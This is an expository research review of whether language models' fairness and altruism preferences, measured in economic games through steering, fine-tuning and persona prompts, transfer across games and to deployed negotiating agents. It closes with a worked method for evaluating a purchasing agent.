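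Preferences can also look very consistent within one kind of question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They fitted rankings to some of the answers and predicted the rest with 94% accuracy, but still report a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. Predicting more answers to the same kind of question is much easier than predicting what a model will do in a different task.

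### A baseline that fitted preferences must beat

A preference measured in one game should at least predict choices in another better than a rule that contains no preference. One good rule for this comparison is to predict that a model will choose each number as often in the second game as it did in the first. This baseline would do well if the model tends to answer 5 regardless of the game. It should do badly for a cooperative player that moves from the public goods game to the common-pool game, because cooperation usually calls for high numbers in the first and low numbers in the second.

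The preferences measured in one game should also predict choices in the other better than a model of a purely selfish player with the same error parameters. If they don't, then at most a tendency to maximize one's own payoff has carried over.

The following score would show how much of a preference carries over:

share carried over = (baseline's error − transferred model's error) / (baseline's error − refitted model's error)

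The refitted model is fitted to the new game and tested on held-out scenarios. If the errors are 2.0 for the baseline, 1.2 for the refitted model and 1.4 for the transferred model, the score is 0.75. For a fair test, the transferred and refitted models should have the same error parameters, so that only their preferences differ.

A high score without a persona would be good evidence of a general preference if the games were ones where the same preference calls for different actions. The evidence would be stronger if the preference also predicted choices in elicitation tasks. A score near zero would be evidence against a general preference, but only if the refitted model clearly beat the baseline. Otherwise, the choices in the new game may be too noisy to reveal any preference.

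In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate people in public goods games, bargaining games and variants of the 11–20 game, using profiles based on human behaviour in earlier experiments. Profiles from one type of game sometimes made predictions about another type less accurate than using no profile.

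## Whether a change made to a model spreads across games

Researchers can alter a model and see how far the change spreads across games, instead of predicting its choices in a new game. If a single internal disposition drives sharing in several games, altering it in one game should shift choices in the others in the same direction, whereas if the model has a separate habit for each game, choices in the others should change little.

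If a change to a model affects its choices in one game but not in others, that is good evidence against a single disposition, provided the choices in the other games were not already at their limit. Spread across games is weaker evidence for a single disposition, because the change may have altered something other than a preference about payoffs, such as the model's predictions about other players or how it picks numbers.

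### A vector from the dictator game

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a direction in those activations that researchers add or subtract to change the model's behaviour without changing the prompt. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B from the dictator game.

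Two prompts differed in one word, describing the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% of the money when called generous and 22.1% when called selfish. With neither word it gave away 46.4%, so the word "selfish" accounted for nearly all of the difference.

The researchers then compared the activations under the two prompts using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked out 2,048 features that distinguished the prompts consistently, including when they changed the stake or replaced "selfish" with "egoistic". They built the vector from 655 of these, which they had been able to link to either quick judgements or multi-step reasoning:

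steering vector = sum over features of (activation when generous − activation when selfish) × direction of the feature

steered activations = original activations + strength × steering vector

To check that the features influence the gift, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but set some features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Doing this to the features linked to multi-step reasoning cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen features from outside the vector cut it by only 0.6 points.

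They next applied the vector to other games, with prompts that didn't describe the model as generous or selfish. Adding the vector raised contributions to a public good, ultimatum offers, and gifts in dictator games where the recipient got either $4 or $0.25 for each dollar given, while subtracting it lowered them. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added, and 2.8% with it subtracted.

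A vector that made the model write larger numbers would also produce these increases. As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three reasoning questions with numerical answers. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a whole lake on day eight, and the model has to work out when it covered half. Steering barely changed the answers, so the vector does not inflate numbers in general.

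The control doesn't rule out a narrower explanation, that the vector moves choices from the bottom of a range towards its middle. Such a vector could have much the same effects in the games, where the model picks a number from a range, and none on the reasoning questions, which each have one correct answer. Some of the selected features promote words such as "split", "50" and "middle", and others promote "zero".

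The modified dictator games could separate a pull toward the midpoint from a preference for equality. When each dollar given becomes $4 for the recipient, equal payoffs require a gift of $20, and when it becomes 25 cents, they require $80. A player drawn to the midpoint would give $50 both times. Zhang and colleagues discuss only the direction in which the gifts moved, which is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

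"Altruism" is a doubtful name for the vector, whose effects fit a preference for equality better than one for altruism or efficiency. Adding it raised the lowest offer the model would accept as ultimatum responder, but a player who cared more about the proposer's payoff would have become less willing to refuse. The vector also doesn't seem to promote efficiency, because it raised gifts even when three-quarters of each dollar was lost before reaching the recipient.

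### A shared direction and a shared level

Before steering, Llama gave away 46.4% in the dictator game but invested only 16.4% in the trust game. Some of that gap may reflect expectations about how much the banker would return. But the steering results would look just as good if the gap were a real inconsistency, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a model plays a dictator game with $100 of its own, then a "taking game" in which the other player holds the $100 and the model decides how much to leave. Both games offer the same final splits, so a player with a definite preference about payoffs should choose the same split in each.

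| Steering | Gives in the dictator game | Leaves in the taking game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards selfishness | $10 | $40 | $30 |
| None | $20 | $50 | $30 |
| Towards generosity | $30 | $60 | $30 |

The steering works perfectly here, since it moves both amounts in the same direction by $10. But the model is as inconsistent as it was before steering. If we used its dictator gift to predict what it would leave in the taking game, we would be wrong by $30 in every row.

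Steering can therefore work across games even though other researchers have found that models behave inconsistently between them. A developer who knows that a vector makes a model more generous everywhere still may not know whether the model will be generous enough in a new setting. To find out, the developer would need to measure how generous the model is in that setting before steering and how much the vector changes its behavior there.

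The gap probably shrank for Llama. Adding the vector moved dictator gifts towards an even split, and if they reached 50%, the gap with the trust investment fell from 30 percentage points to about 7. However, a gift that starts at 46% has little room to rise towards 50%, so the results of the games could have moved closer together without the model becoming more consistent.

### A vector from outside the games

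A vector from the dictator game may carry over to the other games because they also involve dividing money. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) ran a harder test by building an altruism vector from moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping co-workers. Qwen 2.5-7B answered 50 of these dilemmas under instructions to be altruistic or self-interested, and the vector is the average difference in activations between the two conditions.

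In the dictator game, the model gave an average of $15 without steering and as much as $55 with three times the vector added. Its offers also rose in the ultimatum game and in an "apology game", where it decides how much to pay a player who lost $100 because of the model. An average gift of $55 is more than half the money, so neither a preference for equal splits nor a habit of picking the midpoint can fully explain it.

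Steering worked much less well in the other direction. Subtracting up to twice the vector made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more than that raised its dictator gifts and ultimatum offers. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations. Another possibility is that strong steering damaged the model, because it also produced choices that didn't match the stated reasoning and answers that switched between English and Chinese.

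How much a model gives by default may matter too. Qwen gave little, so it had more room to become generous than selfish. Llama started near an even split, and the word "selfish" affected it much more than "generous" did.

Sun and Zhang also found that steering can change what a model says without moving its choices in the same direction. They built a second vector for forgiveness and applied it in a trust game where the other player had already betrayed the model. With more steering, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. The steered model described sending a modest sum, around $30, as a careful way to rebuild confidence. A researcher who scored only the explanations would have concluded that forgiveness had spread to this game.

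A third vector could help researchers separate a model's expectations from its preferences. Sun and Zhang built this vector from scenarios about whether other people would be altruistic. It changed the model's predictions of another player's gifts more than the original altruism vector did, which suggests that the model represents its own generosity at least partly separately from other people's.

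Researchers could use such a vector to find out why a model makes large ultimatum offers. Steering the model to expect a more accommodating responder should lower its offers if it makes them to avoid refusal, but not if it makes them to benefit the responder. Sun and Zhang tested the vector on predictions about other players, so this experiment remains to be done.

### Training on descriptions of other people

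Training changes a model more permanently than steering does. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 invented documents each. The documents, which included news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, were about why people use AI assistants. Users mostly wanted to help others in the prosocial copy's documents and to exploit others in the antisocial copy's.

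The researchers then gave the models a six-item questionnaire about trust in people generally, and the antisocial copy scored much lower than the prosocial one. They also had the models play a trust game as an investor with $10.

When they had no information about the other player's past behaviour, the prosocial copy sent more money than the antisocial copy to people and to users of AI assistants, as the questionnaire would suggest. But both copies sent more than the original model, even though the antisocial copy's questionnaire answers had become less trusting.

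The training may have had side effects unrelated to what the documents said about people. Results from a fishing game, in which five players share a lake and can empty it by overfishing, also suggest this. Groups of the original model kept the lake stocked for the full 12 months in all five runs, while groups of the prosocial copy did so in only 6 of 15 runs and groups of the antisocial copy never did. Since even prosocial training made this outcome worse, comparing the two trained copies with each other is safer than comparing either with the original.

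Kumar and colleagues also showed the models a record of ten earlier exchanges, in which the other player had either returned plenty of money or kept nearly all of it. In some versions a random device decided how much to return, though the rest of the money still went to the other participant. These are the average amounts the two copies sent:

| Who decides the return, and their record | Prosocial copy | Antisocial copy |
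|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $5.40 | $7.20 |

Training changed more than overall generosity, since the prosocial copy did not send more in every row. The two copies sent nearly the same amount when a device with a generous record decided the return, and the antisocial copy sent more when the device had an exploitative record. The antisocial copy did send money, but it tended to send less when people decided the return.

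Expectations about repayment don't fully explain that reluctance. Both copies predicted that an AI user with a generous record would return about $15 on an investment of $10, yet the antisocial copy sent that user less than half as much as the prosocial copy did. A selfish player that expected a 50% profit would have sent everything, unless it disliked the risk.

The dictator game is the best test of whether the training changed preferences, because the recipient can't give anything back. Kumar and colleagues tripled the gifts, as they did investments in the trust game. The prosocial copy gave more to AI users on average, but the antisocial copy's results varied considerably across three repetitions of the training. The evidence that training changed how much the models value other people's payoffs is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changed how they treat people in the trust game.

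Some of the results also depend on the model. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with OLMo 3.1 32B, the antisocial copy sent an unfamiliar person $1.10, the original $2.30 and the prosocial copy $3.40, which is the expected order. The prosocial copy also sent more than the antisocial one to the device with the exploitative record, so the earlier reversal did not recur.

A more direct way to instil a preference is to train a model on the choices that the preference implies. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of GPT-4o on the choices of a self-interested player and another on those of a "moral" player, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions moved towards their intended preferences in the prisoner's dilemma, trust and ultimatum games.

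The researchers then had the models set prices as one of two competing sellers, a task they had not been trained on. The moral version charged less than the self-interested version, whether the prompt encouraged collusion or competition. But a seller who asks what would happen if its rival set the same price should favour a high price, because both sellers earn more that way. The lower prices therefore may not show that the moral preference spread from games to markets.

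The formula alone therefore doesn't predict the low prices, unless "everyone" includes the customers. Lu and colleagues may have taught the model a broader idea of moral behaviour, along with or instead of the specific rule. The change spread, but someone who knew only the rule would have predicted the wrong direction.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is to tell it what kind of player it is. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 a profile such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5" and asked it to play ten game roles. The study varied five traits one at a time: altruism, fairness, trust, risk aversion and strategic sophistication. These "type vectors" are lists of ratings in a prompt, unlike steering vectors, which directly change a model's activations.

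They repeated this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A higher altruism rating led all five models to give more in the dictator game, invest more in the trust game, return more as the banker and contribute more in the public goods game. The rating had little effect in a game about risk with no other player, so the models weren't simply answering with larger numbers when the prompt contained a larger number.

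For each of the 50 combinations of trait and role, Jackson and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between the rating and the model's choices. Each of the other models showed a pattern of correlations close to GPT-4.1's (r between 0.83 and 0.88). In 35 of the 40 cases involving altruism, fairness, trust or risk aversion, at least four of the five models agreed on whether the effect was positive, negative or undetectable.

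This is strong evidence of a shared direction, but rank correlations don't measure the amounts given. The correlation is 1 whether a model's gifts rise steadily from $0 to $50 as its altruism rating goes up, or only from $48 to $52.

Jackson and colleagues also found, for each person, the profile under which GPT-4.1 best matched that person's choices in at least four games, then used it to predict the person's choice in another game. The average error was 11% larger than that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the game being predicted. Guessing with a randomly drawn human choice gave an error 43% larger than that model's. The 11% figure is a little low because the researchers used whichever set of traits worked best for each game.

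GPT-4.1 evidently has a coherent idea of how an altruistic or cautious person would act in different games. It could have that idea without sharing the person's values, as an actor can when playing a character. As with the personas that Abels and colleagues used, the model may be following the same instruction in each game.

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, tested prompts based on the "Big Five" personality traits in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One of these traits is agreeableness, a tendency to be cooperative and sympathetic. When they told GPT-4o and GPT-5 that their agreeableness was 1 out of 5, both models stopped cooperating altogether, whatever the opponent's strategy.

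High agreeableness had a less uniform effect. GPT-4o cooperated more with opponents that always defected or chose at random, while GPT-5 remained much more guarded against them. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a personality prompt biases a model's choices without fully controlling them. They tested only one game, so their results show how the effect varies with the opponent but not whether it spreads to other games.

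They also measured each model's personality with a questionnaire and then put the model's own scores in the prompt. All three models, including GPT-3.5, had scored about 4.2 or 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness. All three cooperated more once the prompt included their scores, which suggests that the scores had not matched how they played before. GPT-5 had often defected in the last round, but with its scores in the prompt it cooperated almost every time with opponents willing to cooperate.

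## From games to deployed systems

Walmart uses language-model agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). A preference that carries over between games is useful to a buyer like Walmart only if it also carries over to negotiations like these.

### What changes when the task is real

A deployed agent that overpays loses its client's real money, but the model gains and loses nothing, as in the games.

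Economists call the client a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe AI agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact for human principals. In most of the games, however, the prompt describes the money as the model's own. For a deployed agent, the weight b has to measure how the agent values the client's payoff, rather than its own, against the other side's. This weight may differ from the one that applies when the model plays for itself. Several models in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games offered less when they advised a person than when they played for themselves.

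Deployed tasks also last longer. A proposer in the ultimatum game makes one offer, but a purchasing agent may exchange messages with a supplier for days. The agent may also have tools, such as web search. If it finds a cheaper seller, it loses less by walking away, so the payoffs can change partway through the task.

Clients don't state most of these payoffs in advance. They rarely say how much extra they would pay to close a deal today, or whether they mind pressing a small supplier hard on price. In one trial at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, an agent bought an employee exactly the same snowboard he already owned. The agent knew only what he had said in an interview of less than ten minutes.

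### Taking the client's side

Suppose a seller would accept anything above $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. A price of $80 splits the $40 gain evenly. If the buyer's agent proposes $80 straight away when haggling would have brought the price down to $65, it has given away $15 of its client's money. People expect a lawyer or an estate agent to take their client's side, and could reasonably expect the same of a language model.

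A model that splits its own money evenly but bargains hard for a client is not necessarily inconsistent. It may give weight to fairness in both cases but treat the client's money as not its own to give away.

The public may not accept this excuse. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how appropriate each way of dividing £10 in a dictator game was. The ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half the participants judged splits made by a person, and half judged splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the social norm rather than their private opinion.

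Both groups rated the even split as the most appropriate. But people rated the model's split lower than the same split by a person whenever the recipient got £7 or less. The difference was 0.21 points for a gift of £4 and 0.10 for a gift of £7, with no clear difference for larger gifts. So people did not judge selfish splits more leniently when the model made them on somebody else's behalf.

People judged models more harshly even when the models weren't stingy. They rated the even split 0.20 points lower when a model made it, a slightly larger drop than for a gift of £3. Some participants may have disapproved of leaving the decision to a model, whatever it decided.

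The dictator game is also a poor model of a sale, because the money is a windfall and the recipient cannot haggle. In addition, the participants were judging as bystanders. Niszczota and Antoniou cite earlier research in which people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice the driver to save more lives, but did not want to own one. Clients may likewise approve of agents that act fairly but not want one to represent them.

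In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged rejections in the ultimatum game. They considered it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. People may therefore disapprove less of an agent that holds out for a better offer than of one that makes a stingy split, even if both are trying to get more for the client.

Being tough can also cost the client money. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Players had a new partner each round and exchanged messages before each choice. Some played against other people, and the rest played against agents that the researchers had made selfish, cooperative or fair. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people, but significantly less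 often with the selfish and cooperative agents.

The "fair" agents balanced their own interest against the collective interest, with slightly more weight on their own. The cooperative agents kept every promise, and many people took advantage of them. A client might therefore do best with an agent that gives the client's interest only slightly more weight. However, the fair agents sometimes broke their promises to cooperate, which few firms would want from an agent negotiating for them. The researchers assigned these dispositions, so the experiment doesn't show how fair a model would be by default.

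### Dividing goods between other people

Sometimes an agent's job is to divide things between other people, so it has no side to take. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) reports how four models divided small sets of goods that the recipients valued differently. In one problem, person 1 values goods A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. The model can leave a good unassigned.

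| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 35, 35 | Perfect equality |
| A | B | 45, 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| A | B and C | 45, 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| A and C | B | 80, 40 | The largest total |

Perfect equality wastes B here and leaves both people worse off than the division in the second row. Nearly all the problems that Hosseini and Khanna took from an earlier study of people had the same feature, so a model had to give equality very high weight to choose the equal division.

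In one problem with a single perfectly equal division, about 33% of the human respondents valued equality highly enough to propose that division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. But when choosing from a menu of divisions for the same problem, GPT-4o and Claude picked the equal one more than 80% of the time. Llama and Gemini almost never picked an equal division from a menu.

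GPT-4o and Claude may have proposed unequal divisions because they couldn't find an equal one. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o did so in only about 17% of its answers, and the others hardly ever did. The models' explanations describe giving out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely produces equality. A deployed agent usually has to write its own proposals, so a multiple-choice test could make it look much more egalitarian than it would be in use.

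When a model was one of the recipients, its divisions changed, sometimes in its own favour and sometimes against it, whereas human choices did not change significantly. When the prompt did not ask for fairness, the models tended to choose the division with the largest total. An evaluator who always asks for the fairest division will miss this tendency.

In *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah of the University of Toronto tested whether the setting affects how models divide goods. They described the same kind of problem as dividing objects between people, heirlooms between siblings after a parent's death, or machines between teams in a company. The description made little difference, whereas in the sharing games rewording often changed what a model gave away.

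One likely reason the setting made little difference is that the prompt listed how much each recipient valued every good, which left less for the story to influence. The descriptions were also short. But this stability isn't clearly good, since a company might care mostly about total output while siblings might care more about avoiding envy. Even when Cookson and colleagues told the models to maximise total value instead of just being fair, the totals rose only slightly for GPT and Claude. The models may have ignored the setting because they had trouble adapting their divisions at all.

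Cookson and colleagues also compared the models with a standard algorithm that maximises the product of the recipients' values. The algorithm did better on every measure, so anyone who has a list of valuations and needs to divide an estate should probably use it.

### Haggling and persuading

Most commercial agents have to deal with someone who can respond. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from three kinds of two-player game. In bargaining, the players take turns proposing how to split a sum that may lose value with each delay. In negotiation, a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price. In persuasion, a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to convince a buyer who doesn't. The researchers later extended the data to more than 80,000 games between 13 models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

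They score the fairness of a bargain as follows:

fairness = 1 − 4 × (first player's share − 1/2)²

An even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. Failing to agree also scores 1, because both players get nothing. In persuasion, fairness is instead the proportion of bad products that the buyer declined to buy. A pair of models could therefore score 0.9 in both games without showing any preference common to both games.

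Changes to the rules had different effects in different games. Letting the players write freely made bargaining fairer but persuasion less fair. For example, when the seller faced a repeat buyer and knew how much that buyer valued a good product, free text lowered the fairness score by 12.7 percentage points compared with a yes-or-no message. Conversation that helps two agents split a sum may also help a seller mislead a buyer, although Shapira and colleagues suggest that free text may just add noise.

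A model's earnings also depended on its role and its opponent. OpenAI's o3-mini earned the least of the 13 models as the first player in bargaining but the third most as the second player. Mistral Large was one of the weaker first players overall, but it was the best choice against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An average over many games can therefore be a bad guide to how well a model will do in one job, and Shapira and colleagues recommend redefining the range of games to match the application. Earnings reflect skill as well as preferences, so these results don't show that a model's preferences changed.

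### Agents in markets

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tests bargaining over supply chain contracts, which is closer to a real job. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain, not counting the cost of delay. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark.

These are measures of efficiency and are of little use for judging fairness. A selfish agent and an even-handed one both want a deal whenever there is something to gain, and the joint gain is the same whether the buyer and seller split it evenly or the buyer takes nearly all of it.

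There is less evidence about agents that trade for consumers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) noted that few studies had systematically examined how consumers' agents negotiate with businesses' agents. The most detailed account of agents trading real goods comes from a developer, Anthropic. In its *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent traded for each of them with a budget of $100. The agents could not consult the employees once trading began. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

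Anthropic ran three more copies of the market, without exchanging any goods. In two of them, each employee's agent was equally likely to use Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

Haiku may be more generous or just worse at bargaining, and market prices are consistent with either explanation. A dictator game played with the client's money could help tell them apart, because it requires no bargaining skill.

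The employees did not notice the gap. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as neutral. The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. An average near 4 doesn't prove that the deals were fair, because deals that favoured opposite sides would cancel out. A firm that relied on such averages could miss a consistent disadvantage.

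Some employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively. This had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or on the prices they paid. It also had no significant effect on the prices they received, once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. The experiment had only 69 participants, all colleagues who volunteered, so it could have missed a modest effect. In the games, however, telling a model to be selfish or altruistic often changed its choices dramatically.

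A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books for employees in six offices. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. A model that consistently weighs its client's payoff against other people's can still serve the client poorly if it doesn't know what the client wants.

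Anthropic reran these markets dozens of times and again found that the choice of model affected negotiation outcomes more than the instructions did. The company also says in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that very little is known about how agents behave in complex, real-world settings with many other agents.

Neither these studies nor the game experiments described earlier used a model's scores in economic games to predict its behavior in deployment. They therefore provide no direct evidence about whether a model that is fair in games will be fair once deployed.

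Project Deal had most of what such a test needs, since two models traded the same goods for the same people. A researcher could have tested Opus and Haiku in several games beforehand, used the results to predict the price gap between them, and compared that prediction with the gap in the market.

### Testing a model for a particular job

Suppose a small firm wants an agent to buy second-hand laptops from private sellers, and an evaluator has to predict what it will pay.

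The evaluator should start by writing down the payoffs and roles. Every dollar off the price moves from the seller to the firm. If there is no deal, the firm buys a laptop from a shop for $350, and the seller keeps one worth about $250. The agent will both make offers and respond to them. The firm also has to decide how hard the agent should press, because otherwise nobody can say whether a price of $300 is a success. The evaluator should then check that the model can work out these payoffs from the instructions it will have once deployed.

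The next step is to choose games that give the agent different amounts of power, including about as much as it will have on the job. A dictator game with the firm's money gives the agent more power than it will have with a seller, while the responder's role in the ultimatum game gives it less. A price negotiation over several rounds is closer to the real task. Simple sharing tasks aren't enough, since the preferences that Abels and colleagues measured in them did not predict play in dilemmas. Each game needs several wordings, because models often choose differently when only the description changes. The agent should also write its own offers, as it will at work, rather than pick them from a menu.

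The evaluator then estimates the agent's preferences from all but one of the games and predicts its choices in the remaining game. If the predictions are poor, there is little reason to trust the same estimates for laptops. If they are accurate, the firm can run a pilot with a few dozen sellers in which the evaluator records a predicted price before each negotiation.

The evaluator can score these predictions in the same way as transfers between games. The baseline might be a naive rule that every sale will close halfway between the two opening prices. The refitted model uses some of the pilot negotiations, and the rest serve as the test. Here are some invented results:

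| Method | Average error in the predicted price |
|---|---|
| Naive rule | $15 |
| Preferences transferred from the games | $12 |
| Preferences fitted to the pilot | $4 |

The best achievable improvement on the naive rule is $15 − $4 = $11, and using the games achieved $15 − $12 = $3 of it. The share that transferred is therefore 3/11, or about 27%, so the evaluator learned something from the games, but much less than from the pilot.

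A small pilot makes this figure uncertain. If the $12 error could be anywhere from $10 to $14, the share could range from 45% to 9%. An error above $15 would make the share negative, and the firm would be better off ignoring the games.

The size of the error in dollars also matters. A $12 error on a $300 laptop may be fine for a firm that buys a few each year, but not for a reseller with a $20 margin. An accurate prediction can still be unwelcome, for instance if the firm wanted to pay $300 and the prediction is that the agent will pay $330.

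The evaluator should repeat the test whenever the model version changes, since versions of one model have differed in consistency as much as models from different companies. Rerunning the games takes little effort and may reveal a change early. But if only 27% of the achievable improvement transferred last time, unchanged game results are weak evidence that the agent will still pay the same prices, so the firm should rerun the pilot too.
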